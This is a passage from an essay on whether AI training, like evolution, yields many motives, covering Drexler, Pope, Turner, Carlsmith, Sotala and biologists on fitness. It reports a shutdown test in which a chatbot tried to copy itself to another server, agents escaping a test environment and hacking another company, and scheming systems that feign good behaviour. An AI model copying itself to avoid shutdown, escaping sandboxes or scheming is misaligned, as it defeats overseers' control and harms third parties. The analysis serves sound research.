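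Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, answers the argument about instinct with an account in which the drive to survive requires only a goal and some reasoning, not a history of selection. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it an email saying that the company had lost interest in that aim and that the chatbot was about to be shut down. The email also spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton's takeaway was "They want to survive like we do". When the magazine's reporter asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

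Drexler accepts the thesis but insists that it applies only if the agent acts on its final goals, rather than merely reasoning about them, and those goals concern the future. His 2019 example was Google's translation system, which had no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Making it smarter would not have given it a reason to gather resources, because doing so would only have delayed the translation. In his 2025 essay, he makes a similar point that a system trained to win a game "isn't trained to 'want' to play frequently ...". Chess training scores only what a program does once a game has started, so it never compares programs that seek out games with programs that wait for them.

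These conditions hold well for translating a sentence and less well for a job that takes days. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* takes the opposing view that a system able to complete a long task will tend to behave as if it wants things. One reader objected that a person can work out a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that people can certainly do one thing without wanting some particular other thing, but the dispute is over whether a system could work out such a plan while wanting nothing at all.

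Recent experience gives Drexler mixed support. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a retrospective on his report, he judges that his general picture of AI development fits quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything he had expected. Page mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident shows that giving a system a task does not keep its actions within the bounds people intended. It does not reveal a lasting drive, because an agent can do this just to complete its current task.

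Instrumental convergence does not show that narrow training produces many motives. Minsky's chess player seeks machinery only because machinery helps it win games, so it still has one learned goal. If it found that it could play better without the machinery, it would stop seeking it. Humans, by contrast, want food and friends for their own sake. Instrumental convergence does answer Zador and LeCun, who infer from the lack of a survival instinct that a system will not try to survive. Whether the system seeks survival for its own sake or only as a means may not matter much to anyone who wants to switch it off.

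It also does not readily apply to a program that represents only chess. Such a program could benefit from a faster computer, but it has no concept of a computer, and no move on the board would get it one.

### How long selection had to work

Human motives also accumulated over a long history, because natural selection rarely removed old ones when it added new ones. Hunger is far older than parental care, which is far older than concern about reputation. Someone who attributes the breadth of human motives to this accumulation would argue that a training run is too short to produce anything similar. Researchers have tried to estimate the length of this history, but none of their estimates measures the number of motives.

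The simplest measure is the number of generations, which is about 280,000 if the human line split from the chimpanzee line about seven million years ago and a generation lasted about 25 years. A training run may involve a similar number of steps or many more, but a step is not equivalent to a generation. Drexler notes that even a poor intermediate state of a network provides information about what to change, while an organism that fails is only eliminated.

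A better measure might be how much information selection adds to the genome. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that the limit is about one bit per generation. For example, if a population doubles and then shrinks back to its old size, selection can discard at most half of the candidates, and halving the possibilities adds one bit. At that rate, selection could have added at most 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, in the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. That is about 6,000 words of plain text for everything selection changed in the human line, including the brain, the hips and the teeth.

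If the limit is right, it counts somewhat against the idea that each human motive took a huge amount of selection. That small file had to hold everything selection changed to make humans fonder of music or knowledge than other apes, along with all its other changes. But those changes built on an animal that already had many wants, and they relied on human upbringing and culture, which the file does not contain. A limit also does not establish how many bits a motive takes.

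The limit is disputed. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends an argument that the limit holds whether or not a species reproduces sexually. The physicist David MacKay had reached a contrasting conclusion and attributed the difference to Worden's model, in which an individual's genes determine its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden replies that this assumption makes little difference, and calls MacKay's own assumption about how genes combine to affect fitness "absurd". He agrees with MacKay that both results depend on the choice of model, and that his own argument is not a rigorous proof.

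Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information by comparing the populations that evolve under selection with those that would evolve by mutation and chance alone. If selection fixes exactly *n* positions in the DNA, it has added 2*n* bits, because each position can hold one of four letters. The information about the population as a whole can then grow in one generation by no more than

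*kN*⟨*C*⟩,

where *N* is the population size, ⟨*C*⟩ is the average cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. The information in a typical genome cannot exceed the information about the population, and the information in an organism's traits cannot exceed that in its genome. So the bound covers motives, as it covers any other trait. It gives no fixed number of bits for human ancestors without an estimate of how much their fitness varied.

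Their definition suggests that if selection specified a motive, a second population that evolved under identical conditions would have it too. But nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether curiosity or a love of music would reappear.

The total amount of information in the genome is also uncertain. Its three billion pairs of letters could hold at most about six billion bits. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from a total of about 700 megabytes. Selection weeds out changes in at least 7% of the human sequence, which gives 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They call this estimate naive and show why with a model in which every position in the DNA affects how all the others work. In this model, a genome of five million positions stops improving after about 17 helpful mutations. Any further single change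 would do harm, so the naive method counts ten million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is still as random as it was at the start.

A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two gigabytes, about 40 times the naive figure for the genome. Training didn't necessarily put 40 times as much information into it, since much of the network may be as arbitrary as the DNA in that model. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that a trained network is too small to hold a variety of motives.

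Computation gives the most lopsided comparison. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed some 10⁴¹ operations over about a billion years. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶, so evolution used more than a hundred trillion times as much computation, and somewhat larger runs since then would barely change that. But Cotra's figure treats the average ancestor's nervous system as about as powerful as a tiny worm's. It counts what those nervous systems did during the animals' lives, not the process of selection, and very little of that activity can have affected whether a later species would enjoy music. The estimate is useful for asking how much computation it might take to repeat evolution, but it is poor evidence that a process using less computation could not produce several motives.

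### Motives taken from human writing

A language model can acquire human motives without repeating the history that produced them, because people have written so much about what they want. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". A model has to represent what a writer wants in order to predict the next word of a letter, a novel or an argument, and human writers value staying alive and often pursue power and money. The model learns these patterns, and the right context can trigger them. Drexler writes that language models therefore "echo the biological ancestry of their training data".

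This concession is awkward for the argument from long histories, because a model can learn how frightened people talk and act from existing text, even though selection may have taken hundreds of millions of years to produce the fear of death. It also casts doubt on Zador and LeCun's inference, because natural selection shaped the people who wrote an AI system's training data, even though the system itself never went through it.

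Drexler argues that a pattern a model has learned from text depends on context and that engineers can change it, while an animal's basic drives affect everything it does. That seems plausible for a chatbot that sounds ambitious in one conversation and humble in the next. Whether it stays true after further training with rewards is an empirical question, and Drexler's essay offers no experiment on it. He lists such training among the ways a system could come to act on goals of its own, and argues that risks of this kind depend on design choices that people can change.

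The shutdown test that impressed Hinton is hard to interpret for the same reason. A chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server might have worked out that it could not promote renewable energy once it was switched off, in which case copying itself was a means to an end. It might also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a machine learns from a detailed email that it will be shut down. That would be a pattern learned from human writing, which might or might not amount to a motive. Testing a system that had learned without any human text would help to separate the two explanations.

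When a language model picks up motives from text, it picks up many because people want many things, not because it was trained to predict the next word. A narrow training objective therefore doesn't guarantee narrow goals, since the breadth comes from the data. But this gives no reason to worry about a chess program, which doesn't learn from human writing.

### The absence of a designer

Natural selection produced human motives without anyone planning or inspecting them, while engineers choose an AI's tasks, data and rewards, and can change them when they dislike the result. Drexler therefore finds AI development more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders selected dogs for work and companionship and cattle for docility and milk, and many of the traits they favoured would be a handicap in the wild. The comparison is reassuring only if developers select for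 the right thing, a question on which breeding and recent AI experiments offer some evidence. Drexler's main worry is that developers will select for systems that please people while weakening their judgment and independence. He cites an early example, XiaoIce, a chatbot whose makers trained it to be emotionally supportive and to keep people talking for as long as possible.

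## The case that evolution is the wrong process to compare with training

Breeders and natural selection influence what an animal wants only through its parents. Neither can directly adjust the connections in a puppy's brain, which is roughly what gradient descent does to a neural network. Several critics think this difference invalidates the comparison between evolution and training, no matter how varied the environment or how long the history.

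### Two levels of learning

Natural selection acts on genes, which guide the growth of the brain, including its *reward circuits*. These circuits respond to events such as a sweet taste by strengthening whatever the brain was doing shortly before. The brain keeps learning throughout life, and much of what an adult wants comes from that learning. This is a *two-level process*, in which a slow outer search shapes a faster learner. Gradient descent has only one level, because it directly changes the parameters that produce the system's behaviour.

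Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, divides every learning process into three levels. The top level is the instructions that determine how learning works, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI system. The middle level is what the learner has learned so far, stored in the connections between neurons or in the network's parameters. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this knowledge to the current situation. Natural selection acts almost entirely on the top level, and gradient descent on the middle one. Pope allows some exceptions, since genes directly set up the circuits that regulate the heartbeat and probably some reflexes, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove.

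He and other critics would rather compare training with learning during one person's life. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes compares evolution to engineers, the genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, childhood learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained program.

| In human history | The usual comparison | The lifetime comparison |
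|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers who design training methods |
| The genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward function |
| Learning within a lifetime | No clear counterpart | The training run |
| An adult's wants | The trained system's goals | The trained system's goals |

Byrnes mainly asks how people will build an AI as capable as a human. He thinks the usual comparison with evolution requires three things: an automatic search finds the AI, the search does most of the design work, and the finished AI can think without the search still running. He expects at most two of these to hold. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding generations of machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Automatic search has to run its candidates millions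 of times, so it suits things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that labels pictures. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they rest on a few simple principles but may need weeks on a supercomputer.

Byrnes objects to the usual comparison because he thinks it wrongly predicts how AI will be developed. But he writes that he has no idea which kind of development would make a safe AI easier to build, and he expects "very difficult inner alignment problems" either way, meaning that the system might not adopt the goals its makers wanted.

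### What genes can specify

The size of the genome is one reason to think that natural selection had only indirect control over human wants. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the brain's wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to spell out, so the instructions for building it had to fit through a "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, estimate the mismatch in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a tiny worm with 302 neurons has about 90,000. Its genome can hold up to 200 million bits, which is ample. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing even its sparse wiring would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. They put the human genome at around 10⁹ bits, which is too small by a factor of about a million. Even the genome's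 theoretical maximum of six billion bits is too small by a factor of more than 100,000.

Genes must therefore supply rules for wiring a brain. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, which counts against inferring that a person's wants are nearly all learned. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of quite different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one.

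Shuvaev and colleagues showed how a short set of rules can encode a skill. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to read handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, learned to generate the first one's connection strengths. A digit-reader built from this small "genome" got 94% right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing. With an even smaller genome, the score was 79%. The compression was a few hundredfold to a thousandfold, far short of a millionfold, and reading digits is a modest skill. Still, the result shows that a genome too small to list every connection may specify quite elaborate behaviour, perhaps including some motives.

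Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason that does not depend on size. Suppose engineers want an AI system to care about trees. The system will form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineers cannot say beforehand where in the network that concept will be or how to recognise it, so they cannot write code that rewards the system for thinking about trees. The same problem applies to genes and a person's concept of death. Genes can build a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because those always arrive at the same place, and such a circuit might produce a reward at the sight of a cute face. But Turner doubts that genes can build one that detects thoughts about dying, cheating on a partner or having lower status than someone else.

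Perhaps each concept reliably forms in roughly the same part of everyone's brain, where an inborn circuit could reach it. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind organise themselves quite differently, so the circuit would reach the wrong place. He once put the chance that genes have access to several such mental events at 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because old research traced a chick's supposedly innate pecking to movements it had made inside the egg.

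Readers of Turner's essay suggested ways around the obstacle. Bodies regulated hunger long before large brains existed, so genes could attach new learning to signals that were already there. In imprinting, a crude inborn detector picks out a young bird's mother at the right moment, and the bird learns to follow her. These examples make the 3% estimate look overconfident. But they don't show how genes could have made humans pursue inclusive fitness, because no human ancestor had a concept of it for any circuit to find, and no bodily signal represented it.

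### A liking for sweet food, explained twice

In the usual comparison, natural selection "trained" people in a world of fruit and honey, and modern life, with its ice cream, is the period after training. An engineer who reasons this way would worry that a system that behaves well in training has learned to pursue a proxy, and that pursuing it will cause harm later.

The lifetime comparison starts with a child born last year, whose genes supply reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When the child tries ice cream, the circuits fire, and the child becomes more inclined to do whatever led to the ice cream. Pope points out that this child did not first learn from an ancestral diet and then move to a modern one. Ancestral and modern people are separate training runs on different data, so we should expect them to like different foods. His advice to engineers is "don't reward your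 AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this is not easy, because engineers often use learned reward functions, and nobody knows exactly what those functions reward.

In the usual comparison, the learner acquired the wrong goal from a sound objective. In the lifetime comparison, the learner did what its rewards encouraged, and the mistake is in the rewards, which track the taste of sugar rather than nourishment. The lifetime comparison is more hopeful for AI, since engineers can inspect a reward function and replace it within weeks if they notice the flaw.

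Even within a single lifetime, people's goals still diverge somewhat from the brain's reward signal. The reward for eating ice cream is a burst of activity in a brain circuit, but a child comes to want the ice cream itself. Few people would give up their friends for an electrode that set off the circuit all day. Pope accepts this kind of divergence in AI too, and thinks that training on an objective "almost never" produces a system whose goal is to maximise that objective. A language model predicts text without wanting to, roughly as water runs downhill. Unlike Yudkowsky, Pope expects the result of training to be fairly predictable, because a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things again.

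### Many values from a few rewards

*Shard theory*, Turner and Pope's own account of human motives, predicts that those motives will be broad. It draws on similarities between AI training and learning within a lifetime, according to a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP with Pope as the guest. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person whose reward circuits fire when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends.

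A single reward can leave many such traces. *Shard theory* (2024), a review of the idea, repeats Turner and Pope's example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, to move around in search of it and to picture where it might be. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, which criticises shard theory using evidence from behaviour genetics, one participant guessed that a description of the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while a description of everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. (Heritable values are compatible with shard theory if people inherit somewhat different reward circuits.)

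Rejecting the comparison with evolution is therefore no reason to expect narrow goals. Pope makes this point about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that must copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without wrecking the world. He answers that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, and that a method for giving an AI so narrow a goal may not exist. The practical course, he argues, would be to train a system on broader objectives with many examples to learn from, such as following instructions and doing research. The system would then have "many values beyond strawberry duplication". Pope regards this as good news because he expects many of those values to resemble human ones.

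Shard theory's forecast for a chess program is less dramatic. The program might acquire a tendency to attack when the enemy king is exposed and another to trade pieces when ahead, but these would all concern the board, as would the wants that Yudkowsky's mechanism would give it. These tendencies might not be motives at all, since shard theory has no precise criterion for when such a habit becomes a want.

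The lifetime comparison also changes what the human case can prove. The argument from evolution relies on the contrast between a single criterion, inclusive fitness, and the many wants people have. But inclusive fitness belongs to the outer search, which in the lifetime comparison stands for the researchers. A baby's brain starts with several rewards, for things such as sweetness, warmth and company, and with punishments such as pain. A human childhood is therefore closer to the household robot with a separate reward for each chore, except that each reward branches into many more wants than the engineer listed. Someone who adopts the lifetime comparison can still argue from people's experience that a few rewards in a rich world produce many wants, but they have no human example of learning from a single reward.

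Learning within a lifetime supplies more cases than evolution does. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have each grown up separately, and practically all of them want many things. These cases are weaker evidence for a general tendency than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Everyone starts with nearly the same reward circuits, and nobody has grown up in an environment as narrow as a game of chess. Simulations with an outer search and an inner learner can vary both the reward system and the environment.

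### Whether the human case is still evidence

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), another essay by Pope, is about the leap in ability that Soares fears, but it also applies the objection to goals. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. Natural selection changes the genes once in that time. Because of this difference, he thinks the mismatch between human values and fitness was easy to predict, and that no sensible developer would copy the process. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns used landmines as hubcaps, and from which other carmakers can learn only not to use landmines.

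Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, answers that if respected carmakers were using landmines as hubcaps, it would be worth knowing before trusting anyone else to build safe machines. He also argues that if abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and humans had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, everyone would have taken this as a reason for optimism about AI, so the actual outcome must be some reason for pessimism.

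Pope replied beneath the response that an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dust on his pillow, for example, is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons. He thinks the human outcome was nearly certain whether or not learners in general behave this way. If so, observing it gives us almost no evidence about learners in general.

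Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but the human example may barely change how likely the hypothesis is. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that trained learners generally end up with goals other than their objective. If the mismatch between human goals and fitness was certain under that hypothesis and 98% likely otherwise, observing it raises the 50% to only about 50.5%. If the mismatch was only 20% likely otherwise, observing it raises the 50% to 83%. The disagreement is therefore over how surprising it would have been if humans had wanted fitness for its own sake. Pope seems right that this would have been very surprising, since human ancestors had no concept of fitness.

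Mowshowitz makes a better point when he asks why fresh training runs should reassure anyone. If people today differ from their ancestors simply because they learned from different data, then what a learner ends up wanting depends heavily on the details of its training. AI companies keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods.

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the assumption in Pope's essay that before human culture, everything an animal learned died with it. Kulveit lists many ways animals pass on more than genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones before birth and built structures such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which would make copying a parent easier. So if culture changed everything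 for humans, being able to pass learning between generations cannot be the whole reason.

He suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary search, in which ideas and practices spread from brain to brain much faster than genes change. Neither column of the table accounts for such a process. It matters for explaining the breadth of human goals, because some things people now want for their own sake, such as a good violin or a place in heaven, are products of culture. Nobody knows what share of human motives depends on culture in this way.

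Kulveit also finds the usual comparison reasonably good, but observes that evolution kept the brains of all other species "mostly aligned". This is a problem for Pope, who attributes the human mismatch to the two-level process, because the same process produced those other species. The problem is smaller if "aligned" describes behaviour rather than goals. A squirrel has no more concept of fitness than a human ancestor did, but in its environment, following its appetites still leads it to survive and reproduce.

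### Selection that acts directly on brains

One way to meet the two-level objection is to change the example so that the objection no longer applies. Joe Carlsmith does this in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether training might produce *schemers*, systems that do well in training to gain power for their own ends later. He imagines three kinds of human. One values genetic fitness for its own sake. Another values something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible. The third has other long-term goals and pursues fitness to gain the power to achieve them. He asks which kind evolution could produce most easily.

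To bring this closer to AI training, he has selection act directly on whole brains that already have the concepts needed to represent all three goals. He says the comparison would be closer still if selection had acted on brains from the beginning, in which case human values might have been quite different by the time anyone understood evolution. His version removes both the genome as an intermediary between selection and the brain and the brain's lack of a concept of fitness, which Pope's and Turner's arguments mostly depend on.

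The ambiguity that Hubinger and colleagues described remains. All three humans would have large families, so selection on the number of descendants could barely distinguish between them. The third could have almost any long-term goal, or a great many at once. Direct selection on brains therefore does not guarantee narrow goals, just as selection on genomes did not. But Carlsmith's example leaves open which goals are easiest to reach, and an imagined history cannot show how often real training produces each kind.

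### Looking at AI systems instead

Some critics think the argument over how evolution maps onto training is no longer useful. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a response to the debate around Yudkowsky and Soares's book, draws an analogy with estimating war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so it is sensible to guess that the next one probably will too. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine this way, because there is direct evidence about that war, and even poor direct evidence is better than an average over all wars. Similarly, the essay argues, evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005 to what trained machines would want, but researchers can now train real systems and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

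A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the same dispute, similarly complains that her opponent will not accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan for safe AI, although engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Her examples are about behaviour, however, and Soares worries that good behaviour in training may hide a different goal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that selecting for one thing can produce a creature with other goals, but it accepts no stronger conclusion from evolution. This seems fair, though the comparison with wars needs a qualification. A system that already exists is like the war in Ukraine, and anyone who wants to know its goals should study that system, or something closer to it than evolution, such as an animal bred by people who chose what to select for. A much more capable system that nobody has trained yet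 is more like the next war. Tests on today's systems are still the best place to start, but we have to extrapolate from them to conditions that nobody has observed. Mowshowitz raises the same difficulty about current safety methods, which he expects to fail only once systems become more capable. This difficulty is a reason to ask how far the tests can be trusted, but human evolution gives little help in answering that question.

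## The case that the premises about fitness are mistaken

People on both sides of that dispute mostly assume that natural selection shaped humans by one measure and that humans went on to pursue something else. Some other critics think evolution never had a single objective, and others think humans have not strayed far from the one it had.

### Whether selection had a single target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that selection favours particular traits, and different ones at different times. Factory soot blackened parts of industrial England, which made light-coloured peppered moths easy for birds to spot, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, light moths took over again. Sotala describes this as selection for darkness followed by selection for lightness, with fitness measuring only how strong the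 selection was each time.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. The breeder has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the light version of a colour gene and 80 of the dark version. All of the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, and any trait the breeder chose would have had the higher fitness, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to maximise fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths breed.

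By contrast, an engineer who trains a network to classify pictures keeps the criterion constant. Sotala therefore expects the network to continue doing what training selected it to do, and he sees the human case as weak evidence that an AI system's good behaviour will last as its abilities grow.

Some readers answered that the breeder and the birds differ. The breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, colour matters only because it affects which moths survive. After the soot has gone, selection still favours whatever leaves more surviving young, but no longer favours darkness. Selection can even favour a rule that covers changing conditions, as in hares that grow a white coat for winter and a brown one for summer.

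The target can also shift in reinforcement learning when agents train against one another. A Go program may win with a trick early in training, while its opponents are weak, and lose with it once they have learned to answer it. Sotala replied that the program is still rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse completely. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they spread by killing their rivals. When only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Without the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once the antidote has disappeared, making the toxin is an advantage again.

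The bacteria don't seem so different from the Go program, though, since outreproducing rivals corresponds to winning and making the toxin corresponds to the trick. Sotala's stronger point is that a Go program receives the board as input and could learn to pursue winning positions directly, while no human ancestor had a concept of fitness to pursue. He accepts the modest version of the argument from evolution, that a learned goal can persist after it stops serving its original purpose, but he objects to the inference that an AI system will end up wanting something unrecognisable.

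### When selection lowers fitness

Biologists who study animal behaviour often assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, but most specialists in the mathematics of gene frequencies doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims about maximisation. Two are that a population's average fitness is at a maximum when evolution reaches an equilibrium, and that selection reliably increases average fitness. The other two are that each individual does what is best for its own fitness at equilibrium, and that selection reliably moves populations towards a state in which every individual does so.

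The claims about averages fail when the success of a trait depends on how common it is, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. Sotala borrows a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trees make up a share *t* of the plants, that a bush leaves 10 − 6*t* seedlings and that a tree leaves 11 − 6*t*. A tree always leaves one more seedling than a bush, so trees spread until no bushes remain. The average falls from 10 seedlings when all the plants are bushes to 5 when all are trees, even though selection favoured the more fertile plants in every generation.

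A theorem that the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930 appears to rule this out, because it equates the rise in average fitness with a quantity that cannot be negative. Birch explains that the theorem is exactly true only of a part of the change, the part that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. In the simplest case, this part is

σ²/*W̄*,

where σ² is the inherited variation in fitness (strictly, the portion that comes from adding up the effects of separate genes) and *W̄* is the average fitness. When half of the plants are trees, trees leave 8 seedlings and bushes 7, so σ² is 0.25, *W̄* is 7.5 and the theorem gives a rise of 0.033. The real average falls by 0.167, because the next generation contains more trees and therefore more shade. Some biologists regard the rise as the work of selection and the fall as a change in the environment. Birch rejects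 this, since selection itself produced the extra shade.

### Grafen's proof and its critics

Even in the wood, each plant does better as a tree than it would as a bush, given how the others grow. So the claims about individuals might hold even where those about averages fail. The biologist Alan Grafen has spent many years trying to give the claims about individuals a mathematical basis.

One half of his framework describes how genes spread. Let *w* be an individual's number of offspring and *g* a score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as how much of a certain gene they carry. If inheritance is fair and there is no mutation, the population's average *g* changes in one generation by

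Cov(*w*, *g*)/*w̄*,

where Cov(*w*, *g*) measures how far high scores and large families go together and *w̄* is the average number of offspring. The other half comes from economics. It consists of a set of possible behaviours and a quantity to maximise, and it counts an individual as optimal if no behaviour in the set would give it more of that quantity.

Grafen then proved four links between the two halves. If every individual is optimal, selection does not change gene frequencies, and no other behaviour in the set would spread if it appeared. If all individuals fall equally short, selection still does not change gene frequencies, but a better behaviour would spread. If individuals differ, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness. Finally, if selection does not change gene frequencies and no other behaviour would spread, every individual is optimal. His first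 proofs, in 2002, assumed that individuals do not affect one another's success. In 2006 he extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise.

Birch accepts the mathematics but denies it shows that populations settle where individuals are optimal. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while those with two copies have a serious anaemia and those with none are vulnerable to malaria. If everyone in a population had exactly one copy, everyone would be optimal, so by Grafen's definitions there would be no scope for selection. But on average, a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter would have none. A real population settles into a stable mixture in which many people are far from optimal. The links also hold for cycles like that of the toxic bacteria, which never approach an optimum.

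Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that Grafen's links would be true even if genetic obstacles of this kind were everywhere and animals rarely did what was best for their fitness. The links therefore can't support the assumption that animals do what is best for their fitness. They suggest that support for this assumption, if any, comes from the success of the research that relies on it. Birch likewise proposes identifying the conditions under which selection does maximise fitness, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under them.

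Grafen has moved partway towards this position. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept the technical difficulties but defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework. They think studying social behaviour would be nearly impossible without it. The most recent exchange is about which quantity organisms appear to maximise. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also credits an individual with the help and harm it receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the critics misread the original definition, which counts each offspring only once, and that counting the same offspring for both the helper and the helped leads to wrong predictions. They too call the idea that organisms look designed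 to maximise fitness "an incredibly useful approximation".

None of these biologists and philosophers denies that genes spread when their carriers leave more copies of them than others do. The argument from human evolution requires only that selection keep some variants and discard others by this measure, not that it bring every animal to an optimum. If anything, an animal that falls short of the optimum is another example of selection for one thing producing something else.

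### Conflict within one body

Grafen's assumption of fair inheritance raises a separate doubt about whether evolution had a single objective. A parent carries two copies of most genes, and each copy normally has an even chance of entering an egg or sperm. But some copies reach more than half of the young. Suppose a male would normally father ten young, with an ordinary gene copy reaching five of them on average. A copy that reduces the ten to eight but reaches 90% of those will be in 7.2 on average. It will spread, at least while it is rare, even though it lowers his fertility and so most of his other genes reach fewer young. House mice carry a stretch of DNA like this, the *t* haplotype, which is often fatal to mice that inherit two copies.

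This kind of conflict can affect behaviour. The biologist David Haig has proposed that some genes work differently depending on which parent they came from, and that the father's copy tends to make an infant demand more from its mother than the mother's copy does. In such cases, "the spread of genes" is not a single objective for the whole body.

These conflicts between genes are probably too limited to explain why people want so many things, and nobody has traced friendship or a love of music to them. Fair inheritance benefits most of the genome, so other genes gain by suppressing those that bias inheritance in their own favor. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha's 2018 book treats organisms as the best examples of biological agents because their traits generally show a "unity of purpose".

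Sotala's shifting pressures are a better candidate. He thinks that selection gave humans many separate desires, such as to have sex, to have children and to look after children, each for its own sake, and that upbringing and culture affect how much weight each desire gets. If he is right, the breadth of human motives is no surprise, and it is weaker evidence about what happens when the criterion and the conditions both stay fixed, as they do for a picture classifier trained on one unchanging task.

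But the argument from open environments already reached a similar conclusion. The variety comes from the conditions, whether we describe evolution as a single measure that rewarded different traits in different conditions or as a succession of many pressures. AI companies also change what they train language models to do, adding rewards after the text prediction and revising those rewards as they go. By Sotala's reasoning, such a model should be more likely than a picture classifier to acquire several goals.

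### Whether humans have strayed

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that evolution should be judged by its results. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had stopped breeding, but he knows of none. He thinks Soares is criticizing one detail of the design, that people don't think about fitness, when the design as a whole has been more successful than almost any other.

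A critic replied that selection favours genes whose carriers reproduce more than others, whatever happens to total numbers. Such a gene will spread through a species even if each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less, and even if this drives the species to extinction. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, which would eventually eliminate such genes. The critic seems right that this is a much weaker force. Human motives evolved mainly because some people left more descendants than their neighbours did, and a population of eight billion does not show that people now try to leave more descendants than their neighbours.

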